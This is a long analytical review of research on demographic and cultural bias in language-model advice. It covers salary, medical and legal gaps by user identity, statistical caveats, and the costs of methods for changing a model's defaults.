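Caricature is less of a problem in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) because the cues came from real people. The researchers used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, which also records each person's gender, age, ethnicity and other details. They placed every conversation before a set of new questions and gave the combined text to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

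The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for American government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Kearney and colleagues designed them so that the right answer wouldn't depend on who was asking. A salary question, for example, stated the job, the city, and the applicant's education and experience. A doctor checked the medical questions.

In some of these areas, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between women and men or between Black and White users. The direction of a difference can change from one question to the next, so the researchers also looked for consistent patterns. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for benefits. But Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men and gave women more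 favourable legal answers. On medical questions, both models were more likely to advise users from most non-White groups to see a doctor.

The two models tended to favour the same groups for medical advice (correlation 0.68) and political facts (0.81), so switching models might not help a user much in those areas. For legal advice the correlation was −0.52, so groups favoured by one model tended to do worse with the other.

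The researchers deliberately chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Small cues in the conversation are most likely to change the answers to such questions, so the study probably overstates how often ordinary questions would be affected. The vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa, which makes it hard to separate the effects of race from those of region.

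The largest salary gap was just over $400, or about 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. The researchers call the differences relatively small but warn that such biases could widen wage gaps.

### OpenAI's test with names

The best-known evidence against large gaps comes from OpenAI, which had unusually good data and an obvious interest in the result. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus users sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. They generated new replies to these prompts with different first names stored in the system, then used GPT-4o to compare the replies.

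The researchers tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, all of which OpenAI has since replaced. For GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's most widely used model at the time, they compared replies on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. They found no statistically significant differences in quality by the gender or race that users' names suggested.

They also looked for harmful stereotypes, and had to allow for chance variation in the chatbot's answers. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or a branch of engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. A quarter of all pairs would then match education with a woman and engineering with a man, and another quarter would do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, which gives zero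 in this case.

On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 1% for the others. In the real ECE example, the mix of answers depended on the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with human ratings (0.86), but its ratings for Hispanic names correlated much less (0.34). The finding of few racial stereotypes is therefore less well supported than the finding about gender. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, because the prompts are private.

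A name is only one source of information about a user, and ChatGPT had access to it in only about 15% of chats at the time. The test used the same prompts for every name, so it couldn't detect gaps that arise when groups write differently or ask about different things. The test also didn't vary education or command of English, so its results don't contradict the large drops that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for Claude.

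### How large a significant gap is

Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. With enough data, even a tiny gap can be significant. Suppose a model's salary recommendations vary between conversations with a standard deviation of $1,300. With 4,000 conversations from each of two groups, any gap above about $75 would be significant at the 1% level. With 40 from each, the gap would have to exceed about $750.

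*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, a 2026 study, repeated much of Kearney and colleagues' test and reported how big the gaps were. It used the same PRISM conversations, 26,521 more from a second collection, and three different models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B). Many differences were again statistically significant. Among the significant salary results, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other four areas, the average significant gap ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, and the largest gap was about two questions out of 50.

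The largest difference between recommendations for individual conversations was $20,000, which isn't directly comparable to the average gap of $342. It is fairer to compare the gap with the spread of $1,300 in the example above. With that spread, a randomly chosen user from the worse-off group would still get a higher recommendation than one from the better-off group about 43% of the time.

A small gap can still cost people money if they follow the advice, and a shared platform would repeat the gap for many users. But a user's gender or ethnicity usually would not explain a poor recommendation.

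Researchers who make many comparisons can also easily find a statistically significant difference. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B with 30 requests for career advice, each of which began by stating the user's age, gender and origin. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used significantly more hedges with younger men than with older American-born women, which the paper presents as a hidden form of unequal treatment.

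The difference is about half a hedging word in a 150-word answer. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also compared every pair of eight identities on four measures in both models. That makes 224 tests, of which about 11 should look significant at the 5% level by chance. The paper didn't correct for this and describes its findings as exploratory, so they are weak evidence of any real difference.

### How a topic can stand in for a group

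Models would need to guess users' traits well to tailor advice to those traits. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the traits of PRISM's users from a single conversation. Its guesses were clearly better than always naming the most common group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. The researchers concluded that guesses about identity were unlikely to be the main cause of the differences in advice.

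The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two PRISM users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Users in the same group who discussed the same topic still got recommendations $1,483 apart. Changing only the topic added $194 to that difference, and changing only the group added $25, so most of the variation came from something else in the conversations. PRISM has only 22 broad topic categories, so two conversations in one category can have little in common.

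Topics predicted more when they were defined more narrowly. In the second collection, most participants started from one of 560 ready-made opening messages, and the researchers treated each message as a topic. A statistical model that combined topics, language features and users' traits explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, while those about budget travel or looking for a job led to lower ones.

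Conversation topics can produce gaps between groups because groups talk about different things. In an invented example, an earlier chat about job hunting lowers the recommended salary by $1,000. If 30% of younger users and 10% of older users have had such a chat, the younger group's average recommendation will be $200 lower (20% of $1,000), even if the model has no information about anyone's age.

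The study found examples of unequal treatment between groups of users. Younger users were more likely to discuss job hunting, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. People in Europe and the Americas were more likely to talk about pets, and mentioning pets made the models more likely to advise seeing a doctor about the same symptoms.

Neither effect makes sense as personalisation, because someone's pets don't affect whether a symptom needs attention, and their holiday budget doesn't affect the going rate for a software engineer in Seattle. If wealthier users talk about luxury travel more often, a chatbot that remembers this might suggest they ask for higher salaries than it suggests to poorer users with the same qualifications. The study didn't measure income, so this remains a guess.

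Topic also accounts for only part of the gaps between groups. When the researchers added topics to their statistical models, the small influence of users' traits fell by about 15%. The rest may have remained because the topic labels were too rough or because writing style also matters.

The set-up was also artificial, because the researchers added the same questions to conversations where the user hadn't asked them. Someone who had just been discussing her dog might never ask about salaries in that chat. The results are most relevant to long conversations and to products that carry details from one chat to the next.

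### One group, several signals

Researchers can tell a model that a user is Black by giving the user a typically Black name, writing the request in African American English, adding an earlier conversation or stating it directly. Most studies choose one of these methods and draw conclusions about how the model treats Black users. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared all four in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million prompts for health, salary and legal advice.

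For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much a signal of the user's race, such as a name or an old conversation, changed the answer from the one given without it. Different kinds of signal for the same race changed answers in only partly similar ways (average correlation 0.66). The same kind of signal changed them almost identically for Black and White users (0.98), probably because adding it changes the prompt in much the same way whoever it describes.

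The direction of the gap between groups also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one signal indicated better outcomes for Black users while another indicated worse ones, and the margins of error didn't overlap. Comparing women with men also produced such reversals in eight of the nine. A researcher who used only one signal would have gotten a result that differed from the majority of signals in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

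The models also differed in whether they connected a signal with a group at all. The researchers showed them the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt signalled a Black user.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% | almost none |
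| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | almost none |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | almost none |

Without any signal about the user, Llama and OLMo classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". This is better evidence of a default user than the forced guesses that Panda and colleagues collected, because these models could have declined to guess. It still doesn't show that the models assume a White user when they give ordinary advice.

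OLMo's results suggest that dialect can change a model's advice even when the model doesn't infer the user's race from it. OLMo never classified a user as Black because of dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models', by 4% to 8% depending on the kind of advice. The model seems to have responded to the wording itself, so people who write in that dialect would still get different advice.

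Dialect is also the hardest signal to interpret. The researchers compared requests in African American English with the same requests in standard English, because there was no equivalent White dialect. The dialect versions scored as easier to read, and reading level predicted the advice in all nine combinations. Part of the apparent racial gap could therefore be a response to simpler sentences.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) found that differences in how models responded to groups of users depended on how a user's age, gender or ethnicity was signalled. The study tested six signals on seven models, using 10.5 million responses across advice, medical claims, political writing and personal disputes. Responses differed significantly between groups in one of 24 combinations of task and trait when the system prompt contained a name, but in 20 when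 the user stated the trait outright.

Real conversations fell in between, with nine. Another signal produced exactly the same significant differences in only two of those nine, so testing with names or statements would be a poor substitute for testing with real conversations.

Even the result for real conversations is uncertain, because Weeber and colleagues used only five per group and didn't control their topics. If two of the five women happened to discuss job hunting, the models might recommend lower salaries to "women" in thousands of responses. The large number of responses wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, since they would all depend on the same five chats.

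The results for age conflict. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users, while *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found slightly lower ones for younger users. Both used PRISM conversations, but their models and statistical methods differed. In Weeber and colleagues' test, where users stated their age outright, older users got recommendations up to $5,000 higher. All three results could be correct for their own conditions, but none supports a general claim that chatbots favour the young or the old.

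The choice of signal should depend on what users reveal in practice. People rarely state their ethnicity before asking about a salary, so the experiments with the largest effects may be the least typical of real use. But a product that stores "the user is a 60-year-old woman" in its memory would include such a statement in every chat.

### When men fare worse

Several studies have found that models treat men worse than women, which is not what one might expect if models treat men as the standard case. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a user admits to bad behaviour and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, the user has spent money that a couple had set aside to feed their bees in winter. Each scenario has one version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman".

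Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replied to both versions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies. In scenarios about couples, all ten models were harsher on men. On average, they placed full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 placed full blame on 90% of men and 68% of women. The replies also expressed more sympathy for women and gave more explanations of their behaviour.

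But the versions about couples also changed the partner's gender. The man had wronged a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend, so the models may have been reacting to the victim's gender rather than the offender's. In scenarios about strangers or colleagues, only the user's gender changed, and the gap in full blame shrank to about six points. This smaller gap is better evidence that models judge men more harshly for the same act. The victim's gender doesn't necessarily explain the rest of the gap for couples, since couples may also differ from colleagues in other ways.

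Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies and was also one of the models that blamed men more, so the scoring could have added to the gap. Si and colleagues asked it to describe the wording of each reply, not to judge the case, but a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" still reveals which person in the dispute was a woman.

In this study, the person judged is also the user, so the study is evidence about unequal treatment of users. It's less clear who gets the worse service. In scenarios that involve minor violence or controlling a partner's money, a woman who is told that her behaviour is understandable may get less useful advice than a man who is told that he must stop.

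Other studies are about people the user describes. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) changed the gender and pronouns in 550 sentences and asked models from six families whether each situation was fair. The models tended to judge sentences about men "unfair" more often and sentences about non-binary people "fair" more often.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. They assigned names at random, so applicants of each race and gender were equally qualified on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

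GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so even an average difference of 0.30 points could mean that about one applicant in 17 moved by a full five points. If employers hired everyone who scored at least 80, Black women's chances of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, White women's would be 1.4 points higher, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. Comparing applicants only by gender would not have shown that Black men did worst.

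Newer models mostly have smaller gender gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models on résumé screening and found gaps between men and women of 5.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 1.9 points, in the opposite direction, for GPT-3.5. The gap was below 0.7 points for all four models released in 2026.

These results concern applicants, who may never use the model that scores them. They don't contradict the evidence of male defaults in stories, because a default applies only when the text leaves gender open, as a story can, and a woman's name on a résumé already indicates it.

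### What would tie a gap to a default

None of these studies traces a gap between users to a particular default. To do that, researchers would need to randomly assign users to two versions of a system that differ only in that default. The users would need to bring their own requests and report their own backgrounds, since invented biographies and names give such different results. The groups would also need comparable tasks, with outcomes that matter to users, such as whether an answer was correct or how long it took to get a usable one.

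The calculation is simple:

effect of the default on the gap = gap with the default − gap without it

In an invented example, 80% of users in Ohio and 70% of users in Lahore get a usable first answer from the existing system. Removing the Western default changes these figures to 78% and 75%. The gap falls from ten points to three, so the default caused seven of the ten points. The other three must have another cause, such as less accurate information about Lahore. To detect a seven-point effect reliably, a study would need roughly 1,200 people for each of the four combinations of city and system version, or about 4,700 in total.

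They would also have to check that the change removed the default without affecting the model's other abilities. If retraining made the model better at everything, the gap might shrink simply because both groups' scores were close to 100%.

Several existing studies have some of these features.

| Study | Requests from real users | What the researchers varied | Gap between users measured |
|---|---|---|---|
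| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes, on set topics | Writing suggestions on or off | Yes, in time, edits and style |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Yes, with swapped names | Stage of training | Yes, in stereotypes |
| Dierking and colleagues | No | Training toward opposite defaults | No |
| Tonneau and colleagues | No, but some real earlier chats | Signals of race and gender | Yes, in advice |

Agarwal and colleagues' writing experiment in India and the United States comes closest to testing for unequal treatment on the users' side. It used real people and random assignment, but it didn't include an assistant with a different cultural default, so it can't separate the effect of a Western default from the effect of having any assistant.

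The closest evidence on training comes from a further experiment by Eloundou and colleagues, who compared four OpenAI models' responses to 19 kinds of request before and after reinforcement learning. Harmful gender stereotypes linked to users' names were roughly three to 12 times less common afterwards. This later training reduced the gap between users, whereas the argument that skewed data leads to harm rests on the assumption that training preserves or strengthens the skew.

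One of their examples suggests a reason. Before reinforcement learning, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" about a ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" about chromosomes and algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that the answer was 11. The training may have removed a stereotype directly, or it may have made the model better at arithmetic, so that the name no longer affected the answer. Because reinforcement learning changes so much at once, we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

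Researchers could run a cleaner test with OLMo 2, because its developers published its training data. They could train one copy with more African American English and another with the same amount of additional standard English, then compare the advice each copy gives speakers of the two dialects. If the gap shrank only in the first copy, the training data would be a likely cause. Tonneau and colleagues measured OLMo's dialect gap but didn't retrain the model.

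## Ways to change a default and what they cost

A provider can't wait for conclusive evidence of harm before choosing its defaults, because the system has to respond to every open request in some way. It can give the most common answer, stay neutral, vary its answers, ask the user, infer who the user is, or let the user set a preference. Each option has a drawback for someone, usually that it takes up their time.

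### One toast, six ways

Suppose the woman in Lahore again asks for a toast for her cousin's wedding. If the system gives the most common answer, the toast will mention champagne and she will have to correct it. A neutral toast would wish the couple well without mentioning drink or religion, which would suit any wedding but none especially well. If the system varies its toasts, she may or may not get a suitable one. Asking where the wedding is would probably solve her problem, but the user in Ohio would have to answer the question too. The system could also infer from her earlier chats that she is a Pakistani Muslim. That would spare her the question, but the inference would be wrong if she belonged to Lahore's Christian minority. She could also save a preference such as "no alcohol at family events", if she knew the setting existed.

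As an invented example, suppose champagne suits 70% of the people who ask for a toast. Correcting a wrong toast takes 30 seconds, answering a question takes 10, livening up a neutral toast takes 15, and saving a preference takes 60. The varied toasts mention champagne 70% of the time. The system that infers preferences guesses correctly for 95% of the champagne users but only 60% of the others, because it has less data about people like them.

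| Option | Seconds lost by champagne users | Seconds lost by other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Neutral answer | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Varied answers | 9 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Asking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inferring | 1.5 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Saved preference | 0 | 60 once, then 0 | falls with use |

The commonest answer wastes less time on average than asking does, but the minority does all the work. Varying the toasts shares the work more evenly, at the price of more wrong toasts overall (42% instead of 30%). Asking saves time overall when

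share of users who would get a wrong answer × time to correct it > time to answer the question

For the toast, the left side is 9 seconds and the right side is 10, so asking is slightly worse than not asking. Asking would be much better for a question about tenancy law, where advice for the wrong country could do far more harm than a loss of 30 seconds and the user might not spot the mistake.

An easier compromise is for the model to answer and state its assumption, for example by adding "I've assumed there will be champagne." That gives the user in Ohio very little extra to read and lets the woman in Lahore see what to change. But *Wrong with Confidence* found that models rarely do this.

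### The case for a uniform default

The main argument for giving everyone the same answer is that people who ask the same question deserve equal treatment. Two people with the same symptoms usually need the same advice, and a system that doesn't use information about race can't vary its advice by race. Uniform behaviour is also predictable. Once the system has suggested a champagne toast to the woman in Lahore, she knows what to add to her next request, whereas a system that adapts to her might behave differently after an unrelated chat.

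A system that ignores user traits also takes less work to test. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 18 user identities from six categories: education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Taking one identity from each category gives 648 combinations. A developer with 1,000 test questions would have to check 648,000 answers from a system that adapts to all six traits, but only 1,000 from one that ignores them.

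The weakness of this argument is that the same answer doesn't work for everyone, just as Cheryan and Markus's building without a ramp doesn't. Uniform answers work best when the right answer doesn't depend on the user, as with the going rate for a job, and worst when it depends on something the user hasn't mentioned.

A provider could also treat everyone alike by always giving a neutral toast or always asking where the wedding is, so wanting uniformity is not a reason to make champagne the default.

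### Naming a culture in the prompt

The easiest fix is to add a line telling the model which culture to assume. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' survey test on five open models. Before each of the ten questions about values, they added "You are a citizen of" and a country's name. All five models' answers moved closer to the real averages of the countries named. The mean distance on the map fell by between 29% for Llama 4 and 56% for Llama 3.3.

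The researchers then used a program called DSPy to search for better wording. A language model proposes instructions, and DSPy keeps those that bring the answers closest to the real survey results. The researchers tested the wording on countries left out of the search to check that it worked more widely. The best version of the search beat the handwritten line for four of the five models. It cut Llama 4's mean distance from 2.01 to 0.82, but for Llama 3.3 the handwritten line was better (0.97 against 1.35). Wording proposed by a very small model usually did worse than the handwritten line.

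Some countries also fared worse even when the average improved. The test used new countries but the same ten questions as the search, so the gains might not carry over to other requests, such as one for a wedding toast.

Naming a country can also backfire. When Luther and Brown did this for six countries, seven of their eight models moved closer to the named countries overall, but Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six. Across all the models, the total distance fell by 22% for India but rose by 14% for France.

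### Telling a model to ignore who is asking

Naming a culture gives the model more information about the user. When the problem is that a model reacts to a user's identity, the obvious remedy is to tell it not to.

Panda and colleagues stopped most guesses about gender and race by instructing models to abstain when a question contained no evidence. The models often kept guessing that the asker was well educated, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also kept guessing income and location more than other models did. The researchers didn't test whether the instruction changed the models' ordinary answers. A model can stop naming a group and still write with that group in mind, as Llama did in its story about K-pop.

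*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested a similar instruction on advice. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.6 27B to reflect on biases that a user's characteristics might introduce, and to be fair to every group. The number of significant differences between groups fell from 16 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for questions about government benefits. For salaries it stayed at 18, and the average gap between the most distinct groups rose from $334 to $336. The instruction probably didn't help with salaries because that advice depended mostly on what people had talked about, such as luxury travel, and the instruction didn't mention topics.

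Zhang, Chen and colleagues got similarly erratic results when they told three open models not to use the user's identity. They measured the gap between users as

gap = average of |score for one identity − mean score for all identities|

If three groups of users got 78%, 80% and 82% of their answers right, the gap would be about 1.3 points.

The researchers then tried a method they call identity-robust generation. Software first finds words in the request that describe the user, such as "I am a high school student", and a language model checks whether the answer depends on them. If it doesn't, the system removes those words and answers the rewritten request. An optional last step adjusts the style for the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

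| What the test measured | Change in gap with a plain instruction | Change in gap with identity-robust generation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | −11% | −77% |
| General knowledge | −73% | −89% |
| Handling ambiguous questions | −10% | −73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

The reported average reduction is 77%, but in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the gap was under one point before any fix. The result for general knowledge comes mainly from one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose gap fell from 4.5 points to 0.25.

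The method didn't make answers worse. Llama 3.3 got 80.5% of the misconception questions right with it, compared with 80.3% when users gave no identity. In a check of 500 rewritten questions, people agreed with 98.8% of the decisions about what to remove. But a mistake could spoil a question, as when the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

The full process can take five calls to a language model instead of one. It also acts only on what users state outright, so it wouldn't help with gaps that come from dialect or from the topics of earlier chats.

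Removing the user's identity also leaves the default unchanged. Everyone gets the same generic answer, which for a toast includes champagne. If the woman in Lahore mentions that she is Muslim, the result depends on whether the model treats religion as relevant to a wedding.

### Neutral answers and varied answers

Giving a culturally neutral answer takes extra work when any natural answer would reflect a particular culture. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, tried to produce neutral answers to 100 questions about food, festivals, manners and other customs. They had GPT-4o play five people from different parts of the world. Each answered, read the others' answers and revised, and then the model merged the results, which took 11 model calls per question.

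Eight AI judges found, on average, no cultural bias in 57.6% of the merged replies, compared with 47.6% of GPT-4o's direct ones. The judges differed widely. One found no bias in 99% of the replies with or without the debate, another in about 10% either way, and DeepSeek-R1 in fewer of the merged replies (21% against 30%). In a separate majority vote among AI judges with different cultural personas, the share judged unbiased rose from 69% to 86%, though ties counted as "no bias". Asking in Chinese moved the bias toward East Asia rather than removing it.

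In the paper's example, direct replies suggest hot pot or roast chicken, while the debate adds dishes such as mansaf and ugali. The wider range is more inclusive, but someone planning a dinner may want one good suggestion.

Finkley and colleagues object to neutrality for a different reason. They argue that a model that avoids gender can erase women from stories, because the characters who do get a gender are still nearly all male. They want developers to assign genders to characters more equally, and auditors to stop treating neutral wording as the ideal.

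Developers could balance male and female animals without giving up neutral wording. The six models left 57.2% of the animals without a gender. If they had split the rest equally between male and female, 21.4% of all the animals would have been female, which is more than the 13.4% in the stories people wrote.

An equal split wouldn't be visible in a single story, but it would be over time. Suppose a parent asks for ten stories in which the animal has a gender. If 5% of such animals are female, as in the study, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be male. With an equal split, the chance is about 0.1%. (This assumes that the model makes each choice independently.)

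Varying the default is harder when the options don't suit everyone equally. Few children will mind whether the bear is male, but a family that doesn't drink doesn't benefit when someone else's toast mentions champagne.

### Changing the model itself

Like the fixes described so far, Van Koevering and Field's method leaves the model's weights unchanged. Van Koevering and Field instead changed a small Llama model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They calculated the average difference between one layer's activations for women-associated and men-associated phrasing, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model wrote.

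| Multiple added | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| −30 | "I", "We" and "Our", repeated without sense |
| −15 | Formatting errors, stray brackets and place names |
| 0 | A normal letter |
| +15 | Mostly readable text full of hedges |
| +30 | "you", over and over |

A developer would need a negative multiple to make replies to hedged requests more direct, but even the milder one spoiled the text. The researchers tried only these four strengths and judged the results by eye, so a smaller negative multiple might work. They think the layer stores information about phrasing together with information the model needs to write coherently.

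Changing the pretraining data is more expensive. Luther and Brown cite attempts in Sweden and Japan to pretrain models for one country, which had limited results. A company with users in many countries might need several such models. Adding data also doesn't always change the default, as with the extra pictures labelled "female engineer".

Preference data, which developers use in post-training, is cheaper to change. The best example is the Community Alignment Dataset, built mostly by researchers at Meta. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in how companies usually collect ratings. Some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If raters see only secular replies, those who want a religious one can't express that preference,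 however diverse the raters are.

The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday requests, with each reply expressing different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. By contrast, 21 models answering in English almost always leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

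Raters usually choose from up to four replies. When a model wrote four replies separately, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%.

Sampling more replies is a poor substitute. If each reply independently has probability p of being traditional, the chance of at least one in four is

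1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

so p is about 4%. At that rate, a rater would need 23 replies for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help either, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

The researchers then trained two Llama models toward each set of values in turn. With ordinary sets of replies, even those drawn from 21 different models, a trained model expressed the target values better than the original about half the time, no better than chance. With deliberately varied replies, that rose to about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies for training and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the models could learn these preferences, but not that users would like the outcome.

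The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons aren't in English. The older PRISM collection has 27,172 comparisons, and 1% of them aren't in English. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree instead of relying on one rater. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour.

Even with better data, developers must decide what to do when raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer the secular condolence and a developer pools all the ratings, the trained model may still give that version to nearly everyone. To serve the other 40%, the developer would have to vary the answers or adapt them to the user. The data also has limits. The raters came from only five countries, none in Africa or the Middle East, and a model wrote the "diverse" replies, so the ones meant to reflect traditional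 values may be stereotyped.

### Personalisation, privacy and who does the work

The woman in Lahore wants a toast that fits her family, and she wants salary advice that doesn't depend on her religion. A line such as "Muslim woman, 34" in a product's memory could help with the toast but distort the advice. Weeber and colleagues found that explicit statements like this changed responses far more often than names did.

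One way to ease this conflict is to use a personal detail only when it changes the right answer. Age, for example, affects the right dose of a medicine but not the going rate for an engineer. Identity-robust generation automates that judgement and can also adapt an answer's style without changing its substance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a model adapt its answers for a high school student or someone with a PhD. Simply telling the model to adjust its style made the reading levels differ more but also widened the gaps in answer quality on two of three tests. Adjusting a finished neutral answer and then checking its meaning changed the reading level while keeping those gaps small.

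Another problem with inferring a user's identity is that people don't know it is happening, so they can't object or correct a mistake. Panda and colleagues call this silent personalisation. Mistakes are also likely. When Kimi K2.6 guessed people's traits from a conversation, it scored 33 out of 100 on education, while always guessing the most common level would have scored 60.

Saved preferences come from the user, and narrow ones are safer than broad ones. "No alcohol at family events" keeps the model from suggesting a toast with alcohol without the user having to state her religion, which could lead the model to stereotype her. Anyone who read the preference might still guess her religion, but it reveals less than a profile would.

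Either users or companies have to do the work of changing the default. Van Koevering and Field point out that users could have another model rephrase their requests in a more direct style, but the extra text costs money, so people who use phrasing associated with women would in effect pay more. Expecting people to change how they write is also unfair, especially when the style comes naturally to them. A provider could rewrite requests automatically, but that could override a style that some users chose. Van Koevering and Field would prefer that companies train models to write for a document's reader, as models already seem to do with politeness.

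The maker of a product is often best placed to change a cultural default. If 100,000 users of a wedding app each spent 30 seconds removing champagne from a toast, they would lose about 830 hours. The app's maker might save much of that time by adding one sentence to the system prompt. But if users edit their toasts without complaining, the maker may never find out about the problem.
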